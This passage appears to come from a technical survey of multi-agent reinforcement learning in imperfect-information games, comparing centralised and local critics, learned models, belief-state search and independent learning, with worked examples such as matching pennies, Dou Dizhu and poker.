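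Their main example is a version of the tiger problem for two teammates. When both listen, the team loses 2 and each player independently has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger behind the correct door. The team gains 20 if both open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

Suppose both players listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, guessing if their two reports conflict. Each picks the treasure door 85% of the time, so opening is worth

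0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.175

on average. Subtracting 4 for the two rounds of listening gives −16.175 for the whole plan.

A state-only critic knows where the tiger is but not how many times the players have listened. Under this plan, two thirds of the rounds are listening rounds, so the critic's value for listening is the solution of

Q = −2 + ⅔Q + ⅓ × (−12.175),

which is −18.175. This is the value of listening three times on average, although the players always stop after two.

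The error is much larger later in the game. If both players have heard the tiger on the left twice, it is there with probability 99.9%. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 19.93, so listening once more before opening it is worth about 17.9. The state-only critic's value for listening is still −18.175, because it depends only on the tiger's position, which hasn't changed. This makes listening again look about 38 points worse than opening the door immediately, when it is only 2 points worse.

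The general proof works the same way. Two histories can produce the same belief about the state but different future behaviour, and therefore different rewards. A state-only critic gives both histories the same average value, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

Giving the critic both the histories and the state removes this bias. In the single-player tiger problem, the player learned to listen from a critic that used the reports so far as well as the state. But the extra information can also increase the variance of the update. With accurate critics, the variance is lowest for a local critic, at least as high for a critic that sees all the histories, and at least as high as that for one that also sees the state.

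State-only critics can still work well when players hardly need their memory. Lyu and colleagues tested COMA with different critics on battles from the video game StarCraft, and the state-only critic did best in most scenarios. The units can see everything nearby, and distant units rarely affect what they should do, so popular benchmarks like this one can fail to reveal the bias of state-only critics.

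### What happened in cooperative tasks

Lyu and colleagues designed the Guess Game to isolate the extra variance. Two teammates each see a random bit and guess the other's. The team gets 10 if both are right, 0 if only one is and −10 if neither is. Players can also choose a safe action, which earns 5 if both choose it. Neither player has any information about the other's bit, so guessing earns 0 on average and the safe action is the best they can do.

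When both players guess, an accurate centralised critic gives values of 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for a variance of 50. An accurate local critic always gives 0. In the experiments, players with local critics reliably learned the safe action, while players with a centralised critic did so less reliably. Raising the stakes to 100 and −100, which increases the variance to 5,000, made the centralised critic's results worse, and using larger batches of games improved them. Both results support the explanation that noise in the centralised critic's values made learning less reliable.

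The table compares local critics with centralised critics that see all the histories, using results from both papers. Most of the comparisons used 20 runs per method.

| Task | Local critic | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player tiger problem | Higher reward | The players stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once, which earns −15 on average |
| Cleaner: two players cover a maze with two paths | Higher reward | Both players took the longer path |
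| Move Box: push a box to a near target for 10 or a far one for 100 | Near target | Near target |
| Capture Target: two players catch a moving target together | Similar on small grids, better on a 12-by-12 grid | Fell behind as the grid grew |
| Three navigation tasks | Reliably solved | Some runs struggled |
| Go Together, Merge, Predator and Prey, Small Box Pushing, StarCraft | About the same | About the same |

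The most common result was no clear difference. When there was a clear difference, the local critic usually did better, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to noisy updates. That explanation is less certain for the larger tasks because, unlike in the Guess Game, they didn't vary the noise separately.

A critic given both the histories and the state matched the others on most tasks and clearly beat them on Predator and Prey, despite having the highest variance in theory. Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task because it is unbiased and relatively easy to train. They recommend local critics when no simulator is available. The state-only critic had one unexpected success, on Move Box, where its bias happened to push the players out of the poorer solution and they reached the target worth 100.

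### Noise from future actions

All these tasks are cooperative, and a team can usually do as well with deterministic policies as with random ones. Players in a competitive game often have to keep randomising their actions. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina) shows that this randomness adds noise to GAE, the advantage estimate PPO normally uses, even when a centralised critic is exact.

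The estimate is of an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average. PPO's usual method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), starts from the usual actor-critic signal, the surprise after each move. Without discounting, this is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V(s) is the critic's value for state s. The advantage of the move at time 0 is then estimated as

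δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The later terms help to correct the errors of an inaccurate critic. If the critic is exact, they average zero and only add noise, because each one depends on which action a player happened to pick from its mix.

Suppose both players in hidden matching pennies mix evenly, and the hider lays down heads. Either choice has an expected value of 0 for the hider. But GAE with λ = 1 returns −1 when the guesser calls heads and +1 when the guesser calls tails, so the hider's update depends on the guesser's random call.

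Fan and Farina's alternative, Q-boosting, uses a centralised critic Q(s, a) that values each action in each state. The value of a state is the average over the policy's actions, V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a), where π(a | s) is the probability that the player to move gives to action a. The surprise becomes

δₜ⁺ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ),

and the advantage estimate is

Q(s₀, a₀) − V(s₀) + δ₀⁺ + λδ₁⁺ + λ²δ₂⁺ + ….

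When the guesser calls heads, the hider's reward of −1 equals the value Q gives for that call, so the surprise is zero. The estimate for the hider's move is then 0 in every game. The method also treats chance as a player with a fixed policy, so it averages over future card draws in the same way.

Their theorem has two parts:

- With λ = 1, Q-boosting gives the correct policy gradient on average for any fixed critic, however inaccurate.
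- Suppose play can reach a later decision where the policy mixes between actions of different value. Then for any λ above 0, a sufficiently accurate action-value critic gives a smaller mean squared error than GAE does with an exact state-value critic. In matching pennies, errors below 0.25 are small enough.

Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO) is PPO with this estimate, a critic that sees all the players' information, and a penalty for straying from uniformly random play. Each training iteration takes 4% to 9% longer than with MAPPO. VRPO uses λ = 0.95, so some bias can remain, and it has no convergence proof for neural networks.

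### Two kinds of noise

Lyu and colleagues found that a centralised critic adds noise, while Fan and Farina use one to remove it. Both can be right, as the game of hidden matching pennies shows. The table gives the variance of each player's advantage estimate in this game when both players play each action with equal probability and every critic is exact.

| Estimate | Hider | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
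| GAE with a state-value critic, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-boosting with a centralised action-value critic | 0 | 1 |
| Local action-value critic, used directly | 0 | 0 |

A centralised action-value critic averages out the hider's noise, which comes from the guesser's future call, but only a local critic averages out the guesser's noise, which comes from the coin already on the table.

Lyu and colleagues compare centralised with local action values, so their theorem is about the difference in the guesser's column. Fan and Farina compare a centralised action-value critic with a state-value critic, and this choice affects the hider. In their theorem, they measure error against an action's advantage in the true state, so the guesser's noise doesn't count as error.

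If the critics were exact, the local one would be the best choice for both players. But the local critic has to learn an average over everything its player can't see, and that average changes whenever the opponent's policy changes. The choice between critics therefore depends partly on experimental results.

### Dou Dizhu and poker

Dou Dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two peasants to get rid of their cards first. In 2022, Yang and colleagues introduced PerfectDou, a Dou Dizhu system trained with MAPPO. Its critic sees all three hands, while each policy sees only its own player's hand and the public information. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "Perfect-Training-Imperfect-Execution", a form of CTDE.

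Fan and Farina trained VRPO for 2.65 billion steps, about as many as PerfectDou's 2.5 billion. Over 100,000 deals, with each program playing both sides, VRPO won by an average of 0.152 points per game (standard error 0.004). The landlord's basic stake is 2 points. VRPO's peasants together earned 0.811 points against PerfectDou's landlord, while PerfectDou's peasants earned 0.507 against VRPO's. VRPO needed about 40% of PerfectDou's total training steps to overtake it.

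These matches don't show how much of the gain came from Q-boosting, because VRPO also builds each play from a series of small choices with at most 35 options each, whereas PerfectDou can choose from up to 27,472 at once. VRPO also learned only from the final score, while PerfectDou used a hand-designed training objective. Both programs have centralised critics, so the matches don't test whether centralisation helps. PerfectDou beat DouZero, an earlier program without a centralised critic, by 0.141 points, but those two also differ in other ways.

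VRPO won 33 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand over a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Slumbot, a strong poker program. The reported uncertainty is 19 thousandths, and Fan and Farina don't consider this a decisive win. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. VRPO didn't search ahead during play or restrict itself to a few preset bet sizes. Its advantage estimates varied much less during training than those of PPO or MAPPO, but the paper doesn't report results for either method against Slumbot.

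### A direct test of centralisation

The exact-exploitability benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison. Fan and Farina trained several methods on three of the benchmark games, using the same network design and 2,000 iterations of 2,048 games each. Independent PPO (IPPO) has local critics, and MAPPO replaces them with a centralised one. VRPO adds Q-boosting. The table gives exploitability at the usual λ of 0.95 and at λ = 0, which leaves out all later temporal-difference errors.

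| Game | IPPO, λ = 0.95 | MAPPO, λ = 0.95 | VRPO, λ = 0.95 | IPPO, λ = 0 | MAPPO, λ = 0 | VRPO, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.180 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.090 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.092 |

Centralising the critic makes little difference at the usual setting. MAPPO is slightly ahead in two games and slightly behind in Liar's Dice. The paper's other experiments repeat this setting twice, and MAPPO is ahead every time only in Abrupt Dark Hex.

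With λ = 0, MAPPO has lower exploitability than IPPO in all three games, and less than half as much in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The update then relies on the critic's prediction one move ahead, without later rewards to correct it. IPPO gets worse and MAPPO gets better, which suggests that the centralised critic is considerably more accurate. If each method uses its best λ of the four that Fan and Farina tried, MAPPO's exploitability is 17%, 12% and 4% lower than IPPO's in the three games. However, with a weaker penalty on non-random play and λ back at 0.95, IPPO does better in Liar's Dice, with an exploitability of 0.102 compared with MAPPO's 0.135.

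VRPO has the lowest exploitability in every row, but averaging over future actions explains at most part of its advantage. When λ = 0, the two Q terms in Q-boosting cancel, which leaves r₀ + V(s₁) − V(s₀), the same formula as GAE. VRPO is still 12% to 25% less exploitable than MAPPO at this setting, so the remaining gap must come from other differences, such as how VRPO trains its critic, which also learns from games stored over the previous 64 iterations.

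VRPO is also sensitive to its settings. With the weakest penalty in the experiments, its exploitability rose to between 0.23 and 0.33, the worst of the five methods in all three games. The same happened when it could make the largest policy changes per update. When all five methods, including magnetic mirror descent and phasic policy gradient, used their best settings from any of the experiments, VRPO's exploitability was about 15% to 26% lower than that of its closest competitor.

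## What do learned models and search need from central training?

Besides a critic, which only rates actions, a trainer can learn a model of the game that predicts what happens after each action, and use it to generate practice games. During play, a program can search ahead from the current position instead of relying on a fixed policy. Both techniques work well in chess and Go, but hidden information makes them much harder for a player that knows only its own history.

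### Separating the rules from the opponent's habits

Learning a model is worthwhile when the learner can play only a few real games. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) is motivated by problems of this kind, such as automated cyber defence, where realistic trials are limited. The learner can fit a model to those trials and then train its policy on many games simulated with the model.

Suppose the guesser in hidden matching pennies has to discover the rules, and sees only its own calls and rewards. It wins 60% of the time with heads and 40% with tails. It would get these results if the hider played heads 60% of the time, or if a biased random device decided who won regardless of the hider's choice. The guesser can't tell which is true by playing more games against the same hider. A model fitted to these results predicts well until the hider's policy changes, which happens repeatedly in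 self-play.

Holeček and Lisý call this problem "policy-physics entanglement". It disappears if the trainer records both players' actions, because heads against heads always pays the guesser 1, whatever the hider's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, nine games, one for each pair of actions, are enough to learn all the rules. The case for central information is stronger for models than for critics. The extra detail averages out of the policy update when a critic uses it, but a model has to make predictions about opponents that didn't produce its data, so an average over the old opponents' habits isn't enough.

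They tested the argument on a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the rewards for outcomes involving one particular action. A central model saw both players' actions, and a second model saw only one player's. Both learned when the game ends and which actions are legal. The central model also learned the rewards perfectly, but the second model's reward predictions got worse during training and ended up wrong by about 1 on average, on a reward scale from −2 to 2.

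### Training on imagined games

NashDreamer repeats four steps:

1. Play a batch of real games and record both players' observations and actions.
2. Update a central model, which takes the joint action and predicts the reward, the legal actions, whether the game is over, and what each player will observe.
3. Use the model and the current policies to generate imagined games, several for each real one.
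4. Update the policies on the real and imagined games together, using regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) or magnetic mirror descent.

A separate recurrent network summarises each player's own history. The policy takes only its own player's summary as input, while the critic takes both. If the model were fixed, and both it and the R-NaD updates were exact, the policies would converge to a Nash equilibrium, but in practice the model is approximate and keeps changing.

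The researchers could measure exploitability exactly in three of their five games. One was a five-card version of Goofspiel, in which both players secretly bid cards for a prize and learn only who won each round. NashDreamer with R-NaD ended up about as hard to exploit as R-NaD alone, but needed far fewer real games. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, it matched R-NaD's final exploitability with about a quarter of the real play. Magnetic mirror descent gained less from the model because it had mostly converged in the small games before training on imagined games began. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the model sped up its learning but did not lower its final exploitability.

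In Leduc poker, the default settings did worse than R-NaD without a model. Leduc has six cards, so there are 30 ways to deal one to each player. The loss function penalises the model for representing anything it couldn't have predicted. With the default weights, tracking which deal occurred adds 1.1 × ln 30, or about 3.7, to the loss, and failing to distinguish the deals can add less. Holeček and Lisý prove that this can happen with an example of 101 equally likely outcomes, where an exact model has a loss of about 5.1 and a model that ignores the outcome has a loss below 1. Smaller penalties brought the Leduc results close to those of R-NaD with a replay buffer, which reuses stored games, but the model still sometimes generated deals in which both players had the same card.

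For the two largest games, the researchers trained ten opponents against each finished policy and used the strongest. The table shows the sum of the strongest opponents' gains against each side, which is a lower bound on twice the exploitability.

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5-by-5 board |
|---|---|---|
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 1.155 |
| R-NaD with a replay buffer | 0.499 | 1.223 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.168 | 1.169 |
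| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| NashDreamer with magnetic mirror descent | 0.763 | 0.817 |

By the end of training, the model had clearly reduced exploitability for one learning method in each game and made little difference for the other. Win rates did not match these results. In Goofspiel, NashDreamer with R-NaD was about half as exploitable as R-NaD alone but won only 49.7% of the games between them. In Battleship, the two were about equally exploitable, but NashDreamer with R-NaD won 57%.

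NashDreamer reduced only the number of real games needed. If imagined games are also counted, it used roughly ten times as many steps as R-NaD to reach a similar exploitability.

Holeček and Lisý conclude that central training is "a mathematical necessity" for learning a sound, stable model. This seems right if the rules are unknown and players can't see each other's actions, but it doesn't follow that a good policy requires central training. R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent reach good policies in these games without a model, and the rock-paper-scissors test measured errors in the model, not in the policies trained on it. Players who already know the rules don't have to separate the effects of the rules from those of their opponent's actions. A player could also learn the rules on its own if it received a record of both sides' actions after each game.

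### Why search can't take hidden states one at a time

When the rules are known, an obvious way to search during play is to guess the hidden state, search as if it were visible, repeat this for many guesses and choose the action with the best average result.

Suppose the guesser in hidden matching pennies can accept a payment of 0.25 and leave before making a call. The coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so staying is worth 0 and the guesser should leave. But if the search evaluates staying separately for heads and for tails, it gets a value of 1 each time, because the guesser calls the assumed side. The average is 1, so the search recommends staying.

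This mistake is called strategy fusion. The search has merged two plans, "stay and call heads" and "stay and call tails", into one that the guesser can't carry out without seeing the coin. Using more guesses doesn't correct the mistake. The planners that never listen for the tiger make it too.

The search must also cover hidden states that the player's own cards rule out, such as deals in which the player has a different hand. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a poker player with two kings. If the search covers only deals in which the player has two kings, the opponent in the search effectively knows about them and responds accordingly.

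Finally, in a game with hidden information, a program can't replace the rest of the game with a single number for each position, as a chess program does. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which outcomes involving scissors count double. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. All three actions are then worth 0, so a search that looks one move ahead and uses only these values has no basis for choosing the equilibrium probabilities.

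### Searching over public belief states

A public belief state solves these problems by including the players' beliefs in the position. It consists of everything that has happened in public, plus a probability distribution over each player's private information. The distribution is the one that an outside observer who knew both players' policies would calculate.

For example, suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always bets with the king, bets a third of the time with the jack and never bets with the queen. After a bet, the observer gives the first player a 3/4 chance of having the king and a 1/4 chance of having the jack. The observer gives the second player a 3/8 chance of having the jack, 1/2 for the queen and 1/8 for the king. The second player knows its own card, but the search needs this distribution because the first player has to act without knowing that card. The public history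 alone doesn't determine a value, so, as Garrido-Merchán points out, a value network must take both distributions as input.

Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. If everybody already knows the policies, the two versions are strategically equivalent, but nobody has private information in the modified one. Its position is the public history plus 104 probabilities, and a move consists of 156 more. These moves are prescriptions like the coordinator's, with one coordinator for each opponent.

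In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, so programs can search over them. ReBeL, the program that Brown and colleagues built, trains by playing against itself:

1. From the current public belief state, build a game tree a few moves deep.
2. Run counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) on this tree. In each iteration, work out the beliefs at the tree's edge from the current policies, and ask a value network what each private hand is worth there.
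3. Use the average values at the top of the tree as training data for the network.
4. Move to a public belief state at the edge, chosen using the policies from a random iteration, and repeat until the game ends.

In a simplified version of Texas hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, so the realistic beliefs that self-play produces seem to matter. In the full two-player no-limit game, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69 thousandths.

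*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses one algorithm to play chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly invisible fugitive. The algorithm alternates between running CFR on its search tree and adding positions that seem likely to matter. In Scotland Yard, it won 55% of its games against PimBot, a strong program that guesses possible hidden states and searches each one separately. Student of Games used 400 simulations per search and PimBot used 10 million, but PimBot was no stronger with 10 million than with 1 million. The generality of Student of Games made it weaker at Go, where it won only two of 400 games against AlphaZero, a program designed for games without hidden information.

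### What if the opponent plays differently?

Calculating a public belief state requires both players' policies. This is easy in training, where the same program controls both sides. In a real match the opponent's policy is unknown, and assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium can be dangerous.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows why with a version of matching pennies. The guesser gets 2 for matching tails, 1 for matching heads and 0 for a mismatch. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time. If the guesser searches for a policy on the assumption that the hider does this, every policy earns 2/3 on average, so the search may return "always choose heads". A hider who expects that will play tails, and the guesser will get nothing.

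ReBeL avoids this by choosing a random CFR iteration and searching as if both players had followed the policies from that iteration. Its policy in any one search may be poor, but on average it plays close to an equilibrium, and the opponent doesn't know which iteration it chose.

Student of Games instead adds a choice for the opponent at the start of each search. For each piece of private information it might have, the opponent can either play on or stop and accept the payoff it could already expect. In the matching pennies example, if the guesser starts from the equilibrium policy, the hider loses 2/3 with either coin, so the hider can stop and lose 2/3. If the new policy always called heads, a hider with tails would play on and lose nothing. To ensure that the hider never does better by playing on, the guesser must call heads exactly two thirds of the time. More generally, if the stopping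 payoffs are the best the opponent could get against the old policy, the new policy is no more exploitable than the old one.

### When there are too many hands to list

The programs described above have to store a probability for every piece of private information a player might have. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, where two cards from a deck of 52 make 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of 12 kinds on 40 squares, and there are about 1.4 × 10³³ possible arrangements, too many for any computer to store even one number for each.

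*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) avoids the list by changing the policy only at the decision the player faces. The program samples hidden states that fit the player's history, tries each legal action in each state, and plays out the rest of the game with the existing policies. It then uses the average results to make one learning update to the policy at that decision. This doesn't cause strategy fusion, because the policies in the simulated games still see only what their players would see. In the example with the 0.25 payment, the simulated guesser stays and then calls without seeing the coin, so staying is correctly valued at 0.

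The update must be small because the states are sampled as if everyone had followed the old policies. If the current policy splits evenly between two actions and one is worth 0.2 more, a mirror descent step of size 1 changes the split only to about 55–45. Sokota and colleagues prove that small enough updates of this kind never make a team worse. For zero-sum games they use magnetic mirror descent, which has only experimental support here.

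They tested the team version on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. In the standard two-player game, it raised the average score from 24.24 to 24.62 with about two seconds of search per move. The best earlier method also scored 24.62, but took 180 seconds. With seven cards per player instead of five, the score rose from 23.66 to 24.28, compared with 24.18 for the best earlier methods. The program sampled the hidden cards from a belief network, which had learned to predict them from the player's history. Training such a network requires the true cards, which are privileged information.

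The zero-sum results are more limited. Starting from random play, search with just ten sampled states reduced approximate exploitability from 0.74 to 0.50 in Abrupt Dark Hex and from 0.78 to 0.50 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Ordinary training with magnetic mirror descent reached 0.20 and 0.15 without search. Search also tended to improve a trained policy's results against other programs, but the study didn't measure its effect on that policy's exploitability. The Stratego program Ataraxos later used the same approach.

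Kubíček and Lisý kept the search tree but made it smaller. Their program, LAMIR, learns a model of the game that groups each player's possible information sets into a limited number of clusters. It then runs CFR on the clusters. Like NashDreamer, it learns from complete games with both players' actions and information. During play it needs only its own observations and the learned model, not the rules.

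LAMIR played against R-NaD in large versions of Goofspiel, where the public information can be consistent with more than 10¹⁸ states. It won between 54% and 62% of games with 10 or 13 cards. With 15 cards, it won 80% when it grouped information sets by their legal actions, but 62% when it grouped them by what R-NaD would do. In games small enough to check, it was also less exploitable than R-NaD if it had enough clusters. But LAMIR can't model chance events such as card deals, and clustering can make a player forget information it had earlier, in which case CFR may lose its guarantee.

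Kubicek and colleagues went beyond a single update by continuing to train the policy network during the game, starting from the current position. A second small network handles the opponent's choice between stopping and playing on. A belief network generates possible hidden states, and keeps learning too, because the right probabilities change with the policy. The researchers also tried simpler versions that assume the opponent has followed the original policy, and limited the damage by penalising changes from that policy. If the original policy has exploitability ε and the penalty has strength η, training on the whole game with this penalty leads to an exploitability of at most

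ε + R√(4ε/η),

where R is the size of the largest payoff. This is a loose bound. With ε = 0.01, η = 0.2 and R = 1, it allows exploitability to rise to 0.46. It also doesn't cover separate searches from individual positions, which can do more harm.

In three small games, all the methods made weak policies less exploitable, and the version with the stopping choice usually helped most. But that version slightly increased the exploitability of the strongest policies in Goofspiel and Leduc poker, probably because of sampling noise and too little time to converge. In Battleship, a larger game, training during play won more than 80% of games against a policy that spent the same extra time training from the start of the game, though the single-update method gained very little. In the larger games, the versions without the stopping choice often won more, but these games are too large to compute exploitability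 exactly.

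## Can players learn an equilibrium without a central trainer?

Companies that compete on price have nobody to pool their private records, so each has to learn from what it can see. In independent learning, each player updates its policy using only its own observations, actions and rewards, without communicating with the others.

Self-play on a single computer can still be independent learning, because the definition depends only on the information each player's update uses. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) doesn't qualify, since its updates use both players' action probabilities. Players may agree on an algorithm beforehand, and most guarantees hold only if they do. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues point out in *The Harder Path* (2025) that a complete ban on communication is hard to define, because each player's actions affect the other's rewards and could carry a coded message.

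### Two-player zero-sum games

Independent learning works best in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. If both players have low regret, their average policies are close to equilibrium. Each player can keep its regret low without knowing anything about its opponent. It can also compute its own average policy, because the weights in that average depend only on its own action probabilities.

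Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, gave an algorithm of this kind, IXOMD. It assumes that the game has a tree structure, so only one sequence of states and joint actions leads to each state. The players don't need to know the rules, or even which information sets exist. After each game, a player goes back through its own decisions, from last to first:

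1. It estimates the loss from the action it took as (1 − r)/(p + γ). Here r is the reward, between 0 and 1, p is the product of the player's own probabilities for all its moves up to and including this one, and γ is a small positive number.
2. It lowers the probability of that action according to this estimate and the estimates for its later decisions.
3. It leaves its policy unchanged at every information set that didn't come up.

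With γ = 0.01, the estimator multiplies the loss from a line of play with p = 1/1,024 by 91, whereas ordinary importance weighting would multiply it by 1,024. The estimate therefore averages only about 9% of the true loss. This bias is useful because it makes rarely tried actions look better than they are, so the player keeps trying them.

Suppose the players have X and Y information sets, with A and B actions at each. IXOMD needs about (X²A + Y²B)/ε² games to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, ignoring logarithms and factors for the length of the game. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, reduced this to (XA + YB)/ε² and proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than the ignored factors. If each player has a million information sets with two actions each, and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 400 trillion games for IXOMD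 and 400 million for the newer algorithms.

The improvement comes from balanced exploration, which chooses actions in proportion to how many of the player's later information sets they lead to. Suppose one action leads to a single information set and another leads to nine, all equally likely. A player who chooses evenly between the two actions sees the single information set in half its games and each of the other nine in one game out of 18. If it picks the second action nine times out of ten, it sees all ten equally often. Bai and colleagues' version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) explores in this way, and their version of IXOMD uses the balanced policies to measure how far each update moves. Both require the number of information sets that follow each action, which the original IXOMD doesn't.

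IXOMD's regret bound holds against any opponent, even one that changes the rewards and the rules for chance events from game to game. A player using IXOMD therefore doesn't have to trust the other player to learn the same way, although the two reach an equilibrium only if both have low regret.

### The cost of not seeing the opponent's actions

These guarantees apply to the players' average policies. Learning independently is a disadvantage if the players want their latest policies to be good, and researchers have worked out exactly how large that disadvantage is for games where the players each move once, at the same time.

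Fiegel and colleagues consider a player who faces one of two very similar games. In one, the player's first action loses with probability 2/3 − ε if the opponent plays left and 1/3 + ε if the opponent plays right. In the other, the signs of ε are reversed. The second action loses with probability 1/3 against left and 2/3 against right in both games. The player's equilibrium policy depends on which game it is in, but the opponent's is an even mix of left and right in both. Against that mix, both actions lose half the time, so the player learns nothing about which game it is playing.

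If the opponent instead plays left with probability ½ + δ, the first action's chance of losing differs between the two games by 4δε. The number of times the player must play to detect a difference is proportional to one over the square of that difference. An opponent who always plays left (δ = ½) would therefore let the player tell the two games apart 2,500 times faster than one who stays within a percentage point of the even mix. But if both players must always be within about ε of equilibrium, δ can't be much larger than ε, so the player must play about 1/ε⁴ times. If the opponent could explore freely, about 1/ε² times would be enough.

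The error of the latest policies therefore can't reliably shrink faster than T^(−1/4) after T games, compared with T^(−1/2) for average policies. If only the expected error matters, the limit is T^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues give algorithms that match these limits. In one, both players follow a shared random schedule, so they explore in the same rounds.

The limit disappears if each player sees the other's action after every round, which is information a central trainer always has. The players can then estimate each entry of the payoff table directly, and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the players' latest policies reach the T^(−1/2) rate with high probability. At that rate, halving the error takes about four times as many games, compared with 16 times as many if the players don't see each other's actions.

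The best achievable rate in games with several moves is less clear. Zhao and colleagues proved a last-iterate rate of only T^(−1/8) for these games. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the faster T^(−1/4) rate to games in which each player picks a point in a convex set. The sequence form represents strategies in game trees as such points, so these games may allow a faster rate too.

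### Players who affect only each other's rewards

The number of information sets usually grows exponentially with the number of stages, so even the best bounds above are impractical for long games. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) avoids this growth for a special class of games with any number of players.

In these games, each player has its own hidden state, which depends only on that player's actions and on chance. Players affect only each other's rewards. For example, each user of a wireless channel has its own queue of packets to send, but two users who transmit at the same time interfere with each other. An independent learner's environment normally changes as the others learn, but here only its rewards change, not the rules for its own state.

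The rewards must also have a potential, which here must reflect changes in a player's own state as well as its action. This rules out matching pennies. Starting from a mismatch, the guesser gains 2 by switching, then the hider gains 2 by switching, and they keep alternating. A potential would rise by 2 with each switch, so it would be 8 higher after four switches, even though both players are back where they started. A two-player zero-sum game has a potential only if neither player's best choice depends on what the other does.

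Each player limits its memory by reacting only to its last m observations and the actions between them. Jordan and Kamgarpour analyse this with a surrogate game whose states are these short windows. Beliefs in the surrogate ignore everything before the window, so the surrogate approximates the original game well only if old information soon stops mattering. They therefore assume filter stability, which means that when two different histories are followed by the same action and observation, the distance between the resulting beliefs shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ρ.

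An equilibrium of the surrogate is then an ε-Nash equilibrium of the real game, even against players who remember everything, with

ε = 8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1),

where H is the number of stages and rewards are at most 1 per stage. For 100 stages and ρ = 0.5, a window of 21 observations brings ε below 0.1. With two actions and two observations, a player has about 2 trillion such windows, compared with about 10⁶⁰ complete histories.

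All the players run the same algorithm at once:

1. Play a batch of games with the current policy, but choose a random action a small fraction of the time.
2. From its own records, each player estimates its average reward for each window and action, and how likely each next window is.
3. It works backwards through the stages to estimate the value of each action in each window.
4. It moves its policy a small step towards the best action in each window, and the players start again with a new batch.

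If the players switched to the best actions all at once, their policies could cycle. With small steps, each round of updates approximately increases the potential, which can't rise for ever. The theorem shows that, with high probability, at least one of the joint policies along the way is an ε-Nash equilibrium. It doesn't show how players who can't communicate would identify such a policy.

The number of games and the computing time are both quasi-polynomial, and neither grows exponentially with the number of players. The structure of the game makes this possible, because each player can learn a model of its own state without considering every combination of the others' actions. Liu and Zhang's method for games with information sharing does scale exponentially with the number of players, even though it has a central trainer.

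Jordan and Kamgarpour say that, to the best of their knowledge, their work is the first on provable independent learning in partially observable games. IXOMD had already achieved this for two-player zero-sum games, but the resources it needs grow with the size of the game tree.

### How restrictive are the assumptions?

The table lists what the theorem requires. The last condition concerns the path that learning takes, so it is hard to check in advance.

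| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No player's actions affect another's state or observations | Poker, where players see each other's bets; robots that can block each other's way |
| The rewards have a potential at every stage | Nearly all games between opponents |
| Filter stability | Many games with slowly changing states or accurate sensors |
| Every observation has at least some minimum probability in every state | Perfect sensors, although players can add noise to their own observations |
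| Learning keeps visiting the windows that a best response would visit | Runs in which the players stop exploring something important |

Filter stability is a demanding condition because it must hold after every history, however unlikely. Suppose a coin always stays on the same side and a sensor reads it correctly 95% of the time. One player thinks there is a 0.1% chance of tails and another thinks 5%. After the sensor reports tails, their estimates rise to 1.9% and 50%, so their beliefs are much further apart than before. Filter stability is therefore easier to satisfy when observations are noisy and the state changes often, whereas Liu and Zhang's γ-observability requires informative observations.

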